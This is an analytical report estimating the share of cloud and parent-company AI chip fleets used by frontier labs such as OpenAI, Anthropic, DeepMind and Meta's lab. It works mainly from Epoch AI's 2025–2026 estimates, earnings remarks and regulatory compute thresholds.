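A cloud company's own lab and the independent labs that rent from it both use its AI compute for frontier models, and their shares should be counted separately. Microsoft's own lab probably has a small share, while the independent labs have a large one because of OpenAI.

OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts in January 2026, or about $280 billion. Because most of the contracts are for later years, this share is a poor measure of how many GPUs OpenAI was using at the time, though it is a good measure of how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI.

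Revenue reflects current use more closely. Hood said in July that nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud's revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers outside "frontier model companies". Microsoft Cloud includes Microsoft 365 subscriptions and other software as well as Azure, and its revenue was $214 billion. The frontier companies therefore paid Microsoft at least $21 billion. That is a tenth of Microsoft Cloud's revenue, but it would be a fifth of Azure's if they spent nearly all of it on Azure.

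The frontier companies' share of the GPUs is probably much higher than a fifth, since a lot of Azure's revenue comes from ordinary computing. In April Microsoft said that all its AI products and services together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year. The frontier companies' $21 billion is 57% of that. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and labs also buy storage and CPUs. It also leaves out the GPUs Microsoft uses for research, which bring in no revenue. Still, frontier labs very likely rent at least a third of the GPUs in Azure.

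At $1.30 per H100e-hour, the $21 billion would pay for about 1.9 million H100e all year. That is more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using from all its suppliers at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was renting mainly from other clouds. So the labs must have been paying Microsoft for much besides GPUs, or paying well over $1.30. In either case, Azure's revenue per GPU seems to be higher than the $1.30 rental price, so the lower minimums in Hood's example, 4% and 8%, are safer.

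Microsoft rents some of the GPUs it uses or rents out to customers from other companies. In the first quarter of 2026, one customer accounted for 45% of CoreWeave's $2 billion of revenue, or about $900 million, and Epoch AI thinks this customer was almost certainly Microsoft. At $1.30 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 320,000 H100e for the quarter.

Amazon is a clearer case of one customer dominating part of a cloud provider's fleet. It had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, or about 920,000 H100e. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic was using around 58% of the Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, assuming these chips made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts. The 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors about a rival, so it may be biased. But data centre estimates give a similar share. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus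 Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, half of the 1.4 million. A second site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, probably serves Anthropic too, which would bring its share to nearly three-quarters. These figures don't show how much compute Amazon gives its own lab, and they leave out its Nvidia GPUs.

### OpenAI models that Microsoft runs

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models itself, which fits neither of the two shares. When a bank calls an OpenAI model through Foundry, or an office worker asks Copilot to summarise a document, the chips may be running a frontier model that Microsoft did not develop and OpenAI isn't paying to run. Nadella said in January that OpenAI inference for the Copilots was one of Microsoft's highest-volume workloads.

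Epoch AI's high estimate is that this compute equals up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. It says including or excluding such compute changes its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%. For OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, that is 170,000 to 440,000 H100e. This may not be additional to OpenAI's total, because OpenAI published its capacity in gigawatts without saying whether the figure covers Microsoft's use. Epoch AI thinks the figure probably doesn't cover it.

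For estimating how strong OpenAI's next model could be, I think these chips shouldn't be counted as OpenAI's, because OpenAI can't use them for anything except running its models on Microsoft's services. It couldn't, for example, take GPUs from Copilot to double the size of its next training run. The argument for counting them is that they run OpenAI's models and, until recently, earned it money. OpenAI historically received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's services, but it receives none under the agreement the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. I think the argument against counting them was already better before that change, which has made it stronger.

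The same chips shouldn't count towards Microsoft's own frontier development either, but they belong in an estimate of how much of the world's hardware runs frontier models.

The share of Microsoft's compute that goes to frontier models depends heavily on which uses are counted. In an invented example, Microsoft runs 2.5 million H100e. Its own lab uses 150,000 (6%), OpenAI and other frontier labs rent 900,000 (36%), and Microsoft uses 300,000 (12%) to run OpenAI's models for Copilot and Foundry. Counting all three gives 54%, nine times the share used by Microsoft's own lab. The 54% figure would therefore be a poor guide to whether Microsoft is about to train a leading model.

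This third use also falls under more than one of Hood's three categories. Foundry's customers are Azure customers, while Copilot is a first-party application, so Microsoft could move a GPU from Copilot to Azure without changing which model the GPU runs.

### Faster Azure growth in 2026

Azure has grown faster in each quarter since Hood's remark. It grew 39% in the December 2025 quarter, then 40%, then 43%, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release reports 48% for the September 2026 quarter. *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company expects 49 to 50% next quarter.

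In April, Hood gave no sign that Microsoft had been shifting GPUs from Copilot and research to Azure. She said she expected first-party use and Azure demand to keep competing for capacity, and she again listed first-party applications, research and server replacement as the other uses of new hardware. Microsoft was adding about a gigawatt of capacity a quarter, so Azure could get many more GPUs even if its share stayed the same.

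In July, Hood attributed Azure's better-than-expected growth partly to efficiency gains in its GPUs and CPUs, and partly to bringing new hardware online sooner. Over the year, Microsoft had cut the time between receiving a GPU and running it by nearly half in its largest regions. Faster installation means more of the chips Microsoft owns are running, but it doesn't change what they are used for.

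Azure's growth rate is a worse guide to the split than it was in January for another reason. GitHub Copilot is one of the first-party applications that Hood said get GPUs before Azure. In June it began charging customers by usage, and Hood said the stronger-than-expected consumption helped Azure's results. So GPUs that Microsoft gives to one of its own products can now raise the growth rate that investors use to judge how many GPUs it gives to customers. Usage of GitHub's AI agents, measured in the credits customers spend, more than doubled in the September quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

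Use of the Copilots is rising, but their share of Microsoft's GPUs may not be. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot rose from 15 million in January to over 30 million in July, and the number of conversations per user nearly doubled over a year. But Microsoft said it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of 2026, so the same GPUs could serve four times as many conversations if each took as much work as before. People are giving Copilot longer tasks, which use more compute, so its demand for chips has probably still risen.

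In October Hood said customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply. 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that engineers had freed GPU, CPU and storage capacity, which Microsoft gave to Foundry. Capex for the quarter was $45.2 billion, below the forecast of over $50 billion, partly because outside suppliers of compute had delivered late.

Hood said Microsoft had also earned more per token from high-quality models than it expected, which raises Azure's revenue without any more GPUs. A percentage point of Azure growth was worth about $224 million in the September 2026 quarter, the revenue from renting out 79,000 H100e at $1.30 an hour, but converting revenue to GPUs this way gets less reliable as more of it comes from tokens instead of rented chips. Foundry's revenue had already more than doubled in the year to June. Since many of its customers use models from OpenAI and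 Anthropic, the fastest-growing frontier use of Microsoft's GPUs may now be serving other companies' models. Epoch AI has said it will consider estimating Microsoft's use of OpenAI models separately if that use takes up a large share of the world's AI compute.

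## Estimating the share a frontier lab gets of its parent's fleet

Google and Meta don't publish how many chips DeepMind and MSL get, so outsiders have to estimate it. The most detailed estimate that anyone can check is the one Epoch AI published in September 2026. Its method comes down to one formula:

lab compute = chips owned × share of them operational × lab's share of operational chips + chips rented for the lab

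By this method, DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 46% of the compute Google was running. MSL had about 1 million, including 892,000 from Meta's own chips, or 52% of what Meta was running. Both totals include compute for serving the labs' models as well as developing them, and count chips the labs could use even if some were idle.

The 90% ranges are wide, at 1.01 million to 2.55 million H100e for DeepMind and 606,000 to 1.64 million for MSL. Epoch gives each uncertain input a spread of plausible values, then repeatedly picks a random value for each and calculates the result. The published estimate is the median result, and the range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), choosing the spreads involves some guesswork. The ranges therefore reflect the researchers' uncertainty rather than a measured margin of error.

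### From chips owned to chips running

The estimates of chips owned, 4.98 million H100e for Google and 2.31 million for Meta, come from Epoch AI's companion dataset *AI Chip Owners*. They are the best-documented input but still uncertain. Epoch estimates that Meta owned 829,000 H100e at the end of 2024, whereas Meta had forecast almost 600,000. Nvidia chips alone account for 603,000 of Epoch's estimate, and AMD chips for the rest. Either Meta exceeded its forecast by more than a third or the estimate is too high.

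Chips that count as sold may not be running yet. A server maker may still have to build them into servers and ship them, and the buyer then has to install them in a data centre with enough power and cooling. Epoch AI assumes this takes between half a quarter and two quarters, with a middle value of one quarter.

There is little direct evidence for the range. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Both figures start when the hardware reaches CoreWeave, so they leave out the time at the server maker. Delays can also affect the whole industry at once. In early 2025, many GB200 buyers waited months because the racks overheated.

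Epoch calculates the share of a fleet that is running by dividing its estimate of the fleet one delay before the end of the year by the fleet at the end of the year. If a fleet grows smoothly by a factor g each year and the delay is L quarters, the share running is g^(−L/4). Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, so delays of half a quarter, one quarter and two quarters would leave 85%, 72% and 52% of it running. Meta's fleet grew about 2.8-fold, which gives 88%, 77% and 60% for the same delays. The same delay leaves a larger share of Google's fleet idle because a larger share of its chips is new. Using its quarterly estimates instead of a smooth curve, Epoch gets 69% for Google (55% to 88%) and 74% for Meta (62% to 91%).

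Applying one typical delay to every chip also underestimates how much of a growing fleet is running. Epoch describes an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. If the fleet triples every year, the chips running are the third that started at once and the slow chips that are more than a year old, which are another 22% of the total, so 56% of the fleet is running. Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give 33%. Real delays vary much less, so the operational shares may be slightly low.

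The installation delay changes the estimate of how many chips a lab has, but not its share of the running chips. DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e is 46% of Google's operational fleet and 32% of everything Google owned. The estimate assumes that the lab's chips take as long to install as the rest of the fleet. If Google installs DeepMind's chips first, the lab has more chips than the formula gives.

### DeepMind's share of Google's compute

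Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Cloud. DeepMind's models use part of that half, since Cloud sells Gemini to businesses, and part of the half that Google keeps for itself:

DeepMind's share = Cloud share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use

With Epoch's middle values, the share is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 46%, and the range is 32% to 67%. Gemini for businesses gets 17.5% of the operational fleet, or about 600,000 H100e. DeepMind's development work and consumer products such as the Gemini app and AI Overviews get 28.5%, or about 975,000 H100e.

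Only the 0.5 comes from a disclosure. Epoch chose 35% for DeepMind's share of Cloud (range 20% to 61%) by comparing Google with its rivals. Venture capital firm Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first in selling AI to businesses, OpenAI second and Google third. Epoch agrees with the order but doesn't take Menlo's exact market shares at face value. Anthropic probably served all its customers on less than 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so Google probably needed less than that for its business customers.

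That argument seems to support a figure lower than 35%. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e and used most of its 2025 compute for research and training. Unless serving had grown a lot by December, Anthropic was using at most about 600,000 H100e to serve customers. It would be surprising if Google, with a smaller business, needed as many.

Revenue also suggests that Gemini uses a small share of Google Cloud's AI chips. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, estimate that renting out AI infrastructure brought in over 80% of Google Cloud's AI revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The rest, less than a fifth, came from Gemini and other developers' models, including Claude. Selling a model's output also tends to earn more per chip than renting out the chip, so Gemini's share of the chips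 could be lower than its share of the revenue. But Google may run a lot of Gemini in Workspace without charging for it separately, which would raise its share of the chips. If DeepMind's part of Cloud was 20%, its overall share falls from 46% to 38.5%.

The estimate for internal use, 57% (40% to 81%), is at least as uncertain. Epoch puts it above half because of Alphabet's research spending, an outside estimate of DeepMind's training compute, and Gemini's importance to the company. The main reason for a lower estimate is that Google has many other uses for the chips, above all ads.

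Meta provides a rough comparison, because its ad business is of similar size. On Epoch's figures, about 830,000 H100e of Meta's operational chips were outside MSL. If Google's ads and recommendations used the same amount, they would take 48% of the internal half and leave DeepMind at most 52% of it. DeepMind's overall share would then be about 43%, or less after subtracting the chips used by Waymo, translation and maps. But Google has published so little about its ranking systems that they could easily need half or twice as much compute as Meta's.

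### What it would take for DeepMind to have more than half

Let c be Cloud's share of Google's compute, x DeepMind's part of Cloud, and y its part of internal use. DeepMind has more than half of the total when:

c·x + (1 − c)·y > 1/2

If Cloud gets exactly half, this simplifies to x + y > 1, or x > 1 − y. DeepMind then has a majority only if its models use a larger share of Cloud's compute than Google's other products use of internal compute.

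If DeepMind uses 57% of the compute Google keeps for itself (y), Gemini would have to take more than 43% of Cloud's (x). If x is 35%, y would have to be over 65%. If x is only 20%, y would have to be over 80%, which is hard to believe given Google's ad business. In May 2026 Epoch AI guessed that Google's other internal uses were larger than DeepMind's, which would put y under 50%.

The September range still includes shares above half. If its results are skewed like most of the inputs, the chance that DeepMind had over half is about one in three. The chance is that high partly because the model links the two guesses, so a high draw for x tends to come with a high draw for y. This seems reasonable, because a company that favours Gemini in one half of its business probably favours it in the other.

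### MSL's share of Meta's compute

There is no equivalent of the Cloud figure for Meta, so Epoch makes a single guess at MSL's share of the operational fleet. It uses a range of 33% to 81%, with a middle value of 52%, and calls the choice "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

The outside estimates are a little lower. Analysts estimated that recommenders used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs in mid-2025, which left 40 to 50% for MSL and anything else. They made that estimate before most of Meta's spending on MSL had taken effect, so it is reasonable to add something for the second half of the year. If MSL had 45% of about 1 million operational H100e in mid-2025, it would have needed about 60% of the chips Meta installed between then and December to reach Epoch's estimate of 52% of 1.72 million.

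That is plausible, given how strongly Mark Zuckerberg was favouring the lab by October, but it is more than SemiAnalysis estimates. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis attributes to MSL roughly half of the compute Meta added in 2025 and a surprisingly small part of the 2024 fleet. Meta's operational fleet grew by about 1.16 million H100e during the year, and half of that is 580,000. The lab would have ended the year with 48% of the fleet if it began with 45% of the older chips, or 37% if it began with 10%.

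SemiAnalysis may be counting the older chips differently, since MSL didn't exist in 2024. For the end of 2025, a share of 40–49% fits the evidence slightly better than 52% does.

The last term in the formula is rented capacity. Meta signed several cloud contracts in late 2025:

- CoreWeave, $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year.
- Google, $10 billion over six years, or about $1.6 billion a year.
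- Nebius, another cloud company, $3 billion over five years, or $0.6 billion a year.
- Oracle, reportedly $20 billion over an unknown period.

If the Oracle contract also lasts six years, these contracts add up to between $7 billion and $8 billion a year. However, little of the capacity was running by December. CoreWeave had $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and only its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year, which is about a third of the full rate under its CoreWeave contract.

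Epoch assumes a 25% chance that Meta was renting no compute at the end of 2025, and otherwise that it was spending $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year on rentals. The middle value is $1.06 billion. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, that pays for about 90,000 H100e for a full year. For simplicity, Epoch assigns all of them to MSL, although some may have gone to ads or feeds.

### Which guesses matter most

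The table changes one input at a time to the low or high end of its 90% range and keeps the others at their middle values. With every input at its middle value, the formula gives 1.57 million H100e for DeepMind and 0.98 million for MSL. The published estimates are slightly higher because each is the middle of many random results, which isn't exactly the product of the middle inputs.

| Input | What it rests on | Middle value and range | Lab compute at the low end (H100e) | Lab compute at the high end (H100e) |
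|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepMind** | | | | |
| Chips Google owns | Chip sellers' revenue, analysts' estimates | 4.98M (4.25M–5.85M) | 1.35M | 1.86M |
| Share operational | Mostly judgement | 69% (55–88%) | 1.26M | 2.02M |
| Cloud's share of compute | Statement by the chief financial officer | 50% (45–55%) | 1.61M | 1.54M |
| DeepMind's part of Cloud | Judgement | 35% (20–61%) | 1.32M | 2.02M |
| DeepMind's part of internal use | Judgement | 57% (40–81%) | 1.28M | 1.98M |
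| **MSL** | | | | |
| Chips Meta owns | Chip sellers' revenue, analysts' estimates | 2.31M (1.87M–2.84M) | 0.81M | 1.18M |
| Share operational | Mostly judgement | 74% (62–91%) | 0.84M | 1.18M |
| MSL's share | Judgement | 52% (33–81%) | 0.66M | 1.48M |
| Rented chips | Press reports and CoreWeave's filings | 91,000 (0–279,000) | 0.89M | 1.17M |

Google's one disclosure hardly affects the estimate of DeepMind's share. Moving ten percentage points of compute from internal use to Cloud lowers that share by only 2.2 points, because Epoch assumes that Gemini uses a good part of both. It would help outsiders much more if Google disclosed how much of Cloud's compute runs Gemini than if it gave a more exact version of "about half".

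The delay in installing chips affects the estimate for DeepMind about as much as either guess about the lab's share does. For MSL, the lab's share affects the estimate more than twice as much as any other input.

### SemiAnalysis's 40% for DeepMind training

SemiAnalysis estimates that about 40% of all Google's compute goes to DeepMind's training. Epoch AI treats this as evidence that DeepMind's share is large, but notes that the estimate is hard to reconcile with Google Cloud getting half.

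Training has to fit in the half of the compute that Google uses internally, because it isn't a Cloud product. If training takes 40% of the total, it takes 80% of that half, leaving only 10% of the total for AI Overviews, AI Mode, the Gemini app, ad ranking, YouTube recommendations and Waymo. That 10% would be about 340,000 H100e, well under half of what Meta seems to have been using for its core business alone.

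The estimate also implies that DeepMind had more than half of Google's compute. Adding the 17.5% for business use of Gemini to the 40% gives 57.5%, before counting any of Google's consumer products.

The two figures might use different units. If Google's "half" meant half of the cost, Cloud would have had only about 40% of the fleet's operations per second. That would leave 20%, or about 680,000 H100e, for everything else, which is a larger share but still a small one. SemiAnalysis might also have meant 40% of Google's TPUs, which would be about 30% of the whole fleet. Either way, the 40% is better read as a sign that DeepMind's training takes a lot of compute than as an input to the formula.

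### Research spending as a check

The "Alphabet-level activities" line in Alphabet's accounts, which is mostly shared AI research, dates from 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Alphabet spent $9.2 billion on it that year, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that Alphabet records DeepMind's training costs here and not under Google Cloud, which makes Cloud look more profitable. This accounting also supports the assumption that DeepMind's development compute is entirely in the internal half.

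Epoch compares this spending with OpenAI's. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute, and used roughly 900,000 H100e for that work. Alphabet spent nearly as much and pays less for its chips, so DeepMind could have had on the order of 1 million H100e for research and training, about a quarter of Google's compute.

A quarter is a rough figure, because Alphabet doesn't say how much of the $16.8 billion pays for compute or what it charges its researchers for a chip. Epoch assumes a cost of under $1 per H100e-hour, but the true cost may be far lower. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Google's own cost for a TPUv7 at $1.03 an hour, or about $0.45 per H100e-hour, since a TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Google's older TPUs probably cost more for the same speed, so the average is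 likely between $0.45 and $1.

The table shows how many H100e the 2025 spending would have paid for on different assumptions.

| Share of the $16.8 billion spent on compute | At $1.00 per H100e-hour | At $0.70 | At $0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 380,000 | 550,000 | 850,000 |
| 40% | 770,000 | 1.1 million | 1.7 million |
| 60% | 1.15 million | 1.6 million | 2.6 million |

OpenAI's share was about 42%. At that share and the lowest price, DeepMind's research would have used about as much compute as Google was running for all its internal purposes, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. A quarter of the operational fleet, about 850,000 H100e, fits several combinations in the table, but so would half or twice that amount.

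The accounting line isn't a clean measure of DeepMind's research either. It includes philanthropy, legal and personnel costs, and some fines and settlements, and it may leave out research that Alphabet charges to a particular product. A year's spending also reflects the average number of chips in use that year, which is well below the number in use in December because the fleet is growing so fast. Epoch allows for this by estimating that spending had reached an annual rate of $17 billion to $22 billion by the end of 2025. The accounting line totaled $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $3 billion a year earlier.

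### Development alone

If research and training took 25 points of DeepMind's 46% share of Google's compute, serving its models took the other 21. Business use of Gemini through Cloud accounts for 17.5 of those points, which leaves 3.5% of the fleet, or about 120,000 H100e, to run AI Mode, the Gemini app, and AI Overviews for more than two billion people.

This seems too little, although Google has made these products much more efficient. If they needed 300,000 H100e instead, DeepMind's part of internal use would be about 67%, and its overall share would rise to 51%. If Gemini's part of Cloud was also only 20%, as the revenue evidence suggests, the overall share would fall back to 44%. The two most likely corrections to Epoch's inputs roughly cancel out, so the 46% total could be about right even if its parts are wrong.

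No figure like Alphabet's is available for MSL's research. If the lab divided its compute evenly between development and serving, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, development would have used about 500,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of all the chips Meta was using, including rented ones. The even split is only an illustration, because OpenAI had a much bigger business to serve.

Even that number covers more than work on Meta's most advanced language models, because Epoch counts all of MSL, including its basic research. A core team within MSL, called TBD, concentrates on those models. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, used 32,000 H100s. That was about 2% of the chips Meta was running by the end of the year.

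### The estimates for the end of 2024

Epoch has used the same method to estimate each lab's compute a year earlier.

| | DeepMind, end of 2024 | DeepMind, end of 2025 | Meta's lab, end of 2024 | Meta's lab, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the parent owned (H100e) | 1.36M | 4.98M | 829,000 | 2.31M |
| Operational | 960,000 | 3.42M | 562,000 | 1.72M |
| Lab's share of operational chips | 44% (25–76%) | 46% (32–67%) | 45% (25–81%) | 52% (33–81%) |
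| Rented for the lab | none assumed | none assumed | none assumed | 91,000 |
| Lab compute | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58M (1.01M–2.55M) | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 996,000 (606,000–1.64M) |

Google didn't say how it divided its compute in 2024, so Epoch used its 2025 estimate of DeepMind's share with a wider range. It calls this "a fairly unprincipled guess". The table therefore can't show whether DeepMind's share rose or fell. Nearly all of the lab's 3.8-fold growth comes from the expansion of Google's fleet.

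The evidence for Meta is slightly better. Late in 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use them to train frontier models. Those chips were about 18% of Meta's operational fleet, so the lab's share was very likely above a fifth. Epoch put the middle value below that for 2025 because Meta turned sharply towards frontier models in between. The rise from 45% to 52% is therefore based on a judgement about Meta's priorities rather than a measurement.

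The lab's compute grew fourfold. Growth in Meta's operational fleet contributed a factor of about 3.1, the assumed rise in the lab's share of that fleet about 1.16, and rented chips about 1.12. The fleet's growth is the best supported of the three.

### Applying the method to 2026

The formula still works for 2026, but some inputs that were small or stable in 2025 no longer are. Epoch's model for Google has no term for rented chips. It has needed one since October 2026, because Google is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. These are probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, and whoever updates the model will have to decide how many to assign to DeepMind.

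Counting the chips Google owns has also become harder. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google is selling more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic. Estimates that start from Broadcom's TPU deliveries will credit DeepMind with a share of Anthropic's chips unless they subtract these sales first. If a fifth of the TPUs shipped in the third quarter went to Anthropic, only 1.6 million of the 2 million H100e shipped would have joined Google's fleet.

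DeepMind's part of Cloud may have changed in either direction. SemiAnalysis argued in August that Cloud had won its contest with DeepMind for compute, citing slower growth in the use of Gemini through Google's API. That growth fell from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second, when customers used 22 billion tokens a minute. But Google's fleet also grew by about 38% in an average quarter of 2025. In the third quarter, use grew 45%, to about 32 billion tokens a minute. Google may need fewer chips for each token than it did a year ago, so the growth in tokens may overstate the growth in compute.

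Meta's rented chips could matter most. At the end of 2025 they made up about 9% of MSL's compute. Morgan Stanley expects Meta to spend $17 billion on outside compute this year. Epoch AI noted in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% during 2026. At $1.74 per H100e-hour, 30% more than Meta was probably paying in 2025, $17 billion would rent about 1.1 million H100e for a full year. That is more than the 892,000 of Meta's own H100e that MSL was using at the end of 2025. Some of the money will pay for other things, and Epoch's assumption that every rented chip goes to MSL will be harder to defend as Meta rents more chips.

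## Errors from reading a fleet's size as frontier capacity

### Ranking labs by their parents' fleets

At the end of 2025, Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, and Meta owned a third more than OpenAI used. But Google's DeepMind probably had slightly less compute than OpenAI, and Meta's MSL had a little over half as much as OpenAI. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five labs, including SpaceX's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

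| Lab | Chips the lab's company owned, end of 2025 (H100e) | Lab compute, end of 2025 (90% range) | Lab compute, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74M (1.25M–2.19M) | 384,000 |
| DeepMind | 4.98M | 1.58M (1.01M–2.55M) | 420,000 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19M (0.84M–1.72M) | 209,000 |
| MSL | 2.31M | 1.00M (0.61M–1.64M) | 248,000 |
| SpaceXAI | about 0.55M | 0.62M (0.55M–0.70M) | 203,000 |

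Setting Google's 4.98 million against OpenAI's 1.74 million compares a whole company with a single lab. Ranking labs by their parent companies' fleets also puts Microsoft's and Amazon's labs near the top, although those labs presumably use much less compute than DeepMind or MSL.

Ranking companies by fleet size is misleading about frontier capacity, but it looks more reliable because fleet estimates are more certain than lab estimates. The bottom of the range for Google's fleet, 4.25 million H100e, is almost twice the top of the range for OpenAI's compute, but DeepMind's range contains all of OpenAI's. If the errors in the lab estimates are independent and skewed upwards, as Epoch's inputs mostly are, the chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI is nearly two in five, and the chance that MSL did is about one in twenty.

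Epoch AI warns that overlapping ranges can mislead when two estimates share a source of error. For example, estimates of two companies' Nvidia chips both depend on how many chips Nvidia sold, so overestimating its sales raises both and leaves their order unchanged. That problem is small here because OpenAI's figure comes from the power capacity it disclosed, while DeepMind's comes mostly from TPU sales and guesses about how Google divides its chips.

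The comparison was even more misleading a year earlier. Meta owned 829,000 H100e at the end of 2024, more than twice what OpenAI used, but its lab had about 248,000, or two-thirds as much as OpenAI. The ranges for Meta's lab, Anthropic and xAI overlapped so much that outsiders could not have ranked them.

SpaceX's chips were a good measure of its lab's compute until May 2026, when it began renting some of them to Anthropic. By the middle of the year, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Colossus 1 and 2, its data centres near Memphis. Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google's contract takes roughly another 280,000 from October. SpaceX is adding chips quickly, so its lab's compute may still be growing, but treating the whole fleet as the lab's now includes chips rented to two of its rivals.

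### From Meta's fleet to one training run

Even an exact figure for a lab's compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Meta at the end of 2024 is the best example because it has disclosed several of the smaller numbers.

| Meta, end of 2024 | H100e or GPUs | Share of chips owned | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 829,000 | 100% | Epoch AI's estimate, from chip sales |
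| Chips running | 562,000 | 68% | Epoch AI's estimate, from an assumed installation delay |
| Lab compute | 248,000 | 30% | Epoch AI's judgement |
| Largest training cluster | 100,000 | 12% | Meta |
| GPUs that trained Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 | 4% | Meta |
| GPUs that trained the largest Llama 3 | 16,000 | 2% | Meta |

The weakest step is estimating lab compute from running chips, because the share Epoch AI assumes could be anywhere from 25% to 81%. Meta had published only a target for its fleet, almost 600,000 H100e, and using that figure would put Behemoth at 5% of the fleet instead of 4%. The 4% may be slightly too high, because Meta reported the 32,000 GPUs in 2025, when its fleet was already larger.

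Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model with about twice the compute of GPT-4, but the run would have filled only two-thirds of one of its 24,000-GPU clusters. It later used twice as many GPUs for Behemoth, and by then it had built a cluster with three times as many GPUs as that run used.

Epoch AI doesn't know whether Meta ever used the whole 100,000-GPU cluster for one run, and it's also unclear whether Meta merged the older clusters into the new one.

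The size of a training run is also physically limited, because its chips have to exchange data constantly. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used an average of 250,000 H100s during 2024. OpenAI rented them from at least three cloud companies and seemed to have only one cluster of about 100,000. Dean thought the connections between its data centres were unlikely to be good enough for a larger run.

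A fleet's size is also measured as a speed, in operations per second, while a training run's size is a total number of operations, which depends on how long the run lasts. Meta says each GPU achieved 390 trillion operations per second when training Behemoth, about a fifth of an H100's peak. Assuming the run lasted 50 days, 32,000 GPUs would have performed about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Assuming that Meta's whole fleet trained the model at that speed for 50 days would give 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, 26 times as many. Using the chips' peak speed instead would give 7.1 × 10²⁷, about 130 times as many.

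Errors of this size matter because some governments base rules on training compute. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The US AI Diffusion Framework, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, used a threshold of 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). Behemoth was probably below the American threshold, but an estimate based on the size of Meta's fleet would put it far above.

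### Adding up the world's compute

Epoch AI's estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were running worldwide at that time if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The labs' total is 38% of the 16 million.

Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million gives 51%, but the two figures assume different installation delays. The 6.1 million includes estimates for DeepMind and MSL that assume a delay of about one quarter, while the 12 million assumes two. With a two-quarter delay, fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running, and the estimates fall to about 1.26 million for DeepMind and 0.84 million for MSL. The five labs' total is then about 5.7 million, or 47% of the chips running.

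Epoch AI's finding that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's compute holds in both cases, but only narrowly in the slower one. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI thinks this compute could raise the labs' share by up to about five percentage points, which would bring the slower case to roughly half. Its September estimate for Anthropic already includes such compute, so the true increase is probably smaller.

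Counting all of Google's and Meta's chips as frontier compute raises the total from 6.1 million to 10.8 million, which is from a minority to a majority (54%) of the roughly 20 million sold by then. It also double-counts the chips that Anthropic rents from Google. The 71% of world compute that Epoch AI attributes to the five largest owners is even further from the labs' share, because those owners include Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which rent out much of their compute.

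Epoch AI doesn't try to break down the compute used outside the five labs, but thinks much of it goes to smaller developers of language models, to running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and to models for images, sound, biology, robotics and recommendations. Google and Meta alone were running up to 2.7 million H100e outside their frontier labs, some of it for Anthropic and other cloud customers.

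Some of the remaining compute is arguably frontier work. The five labs are all American, but Epoch AI says it would in principle include the leading Chinese labs. Dean put frontier development in China at about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2024. Adding a few points for China would raise the frontier share above half in the slower installation case, so "less than half" depends partly on which labs count as frontier.

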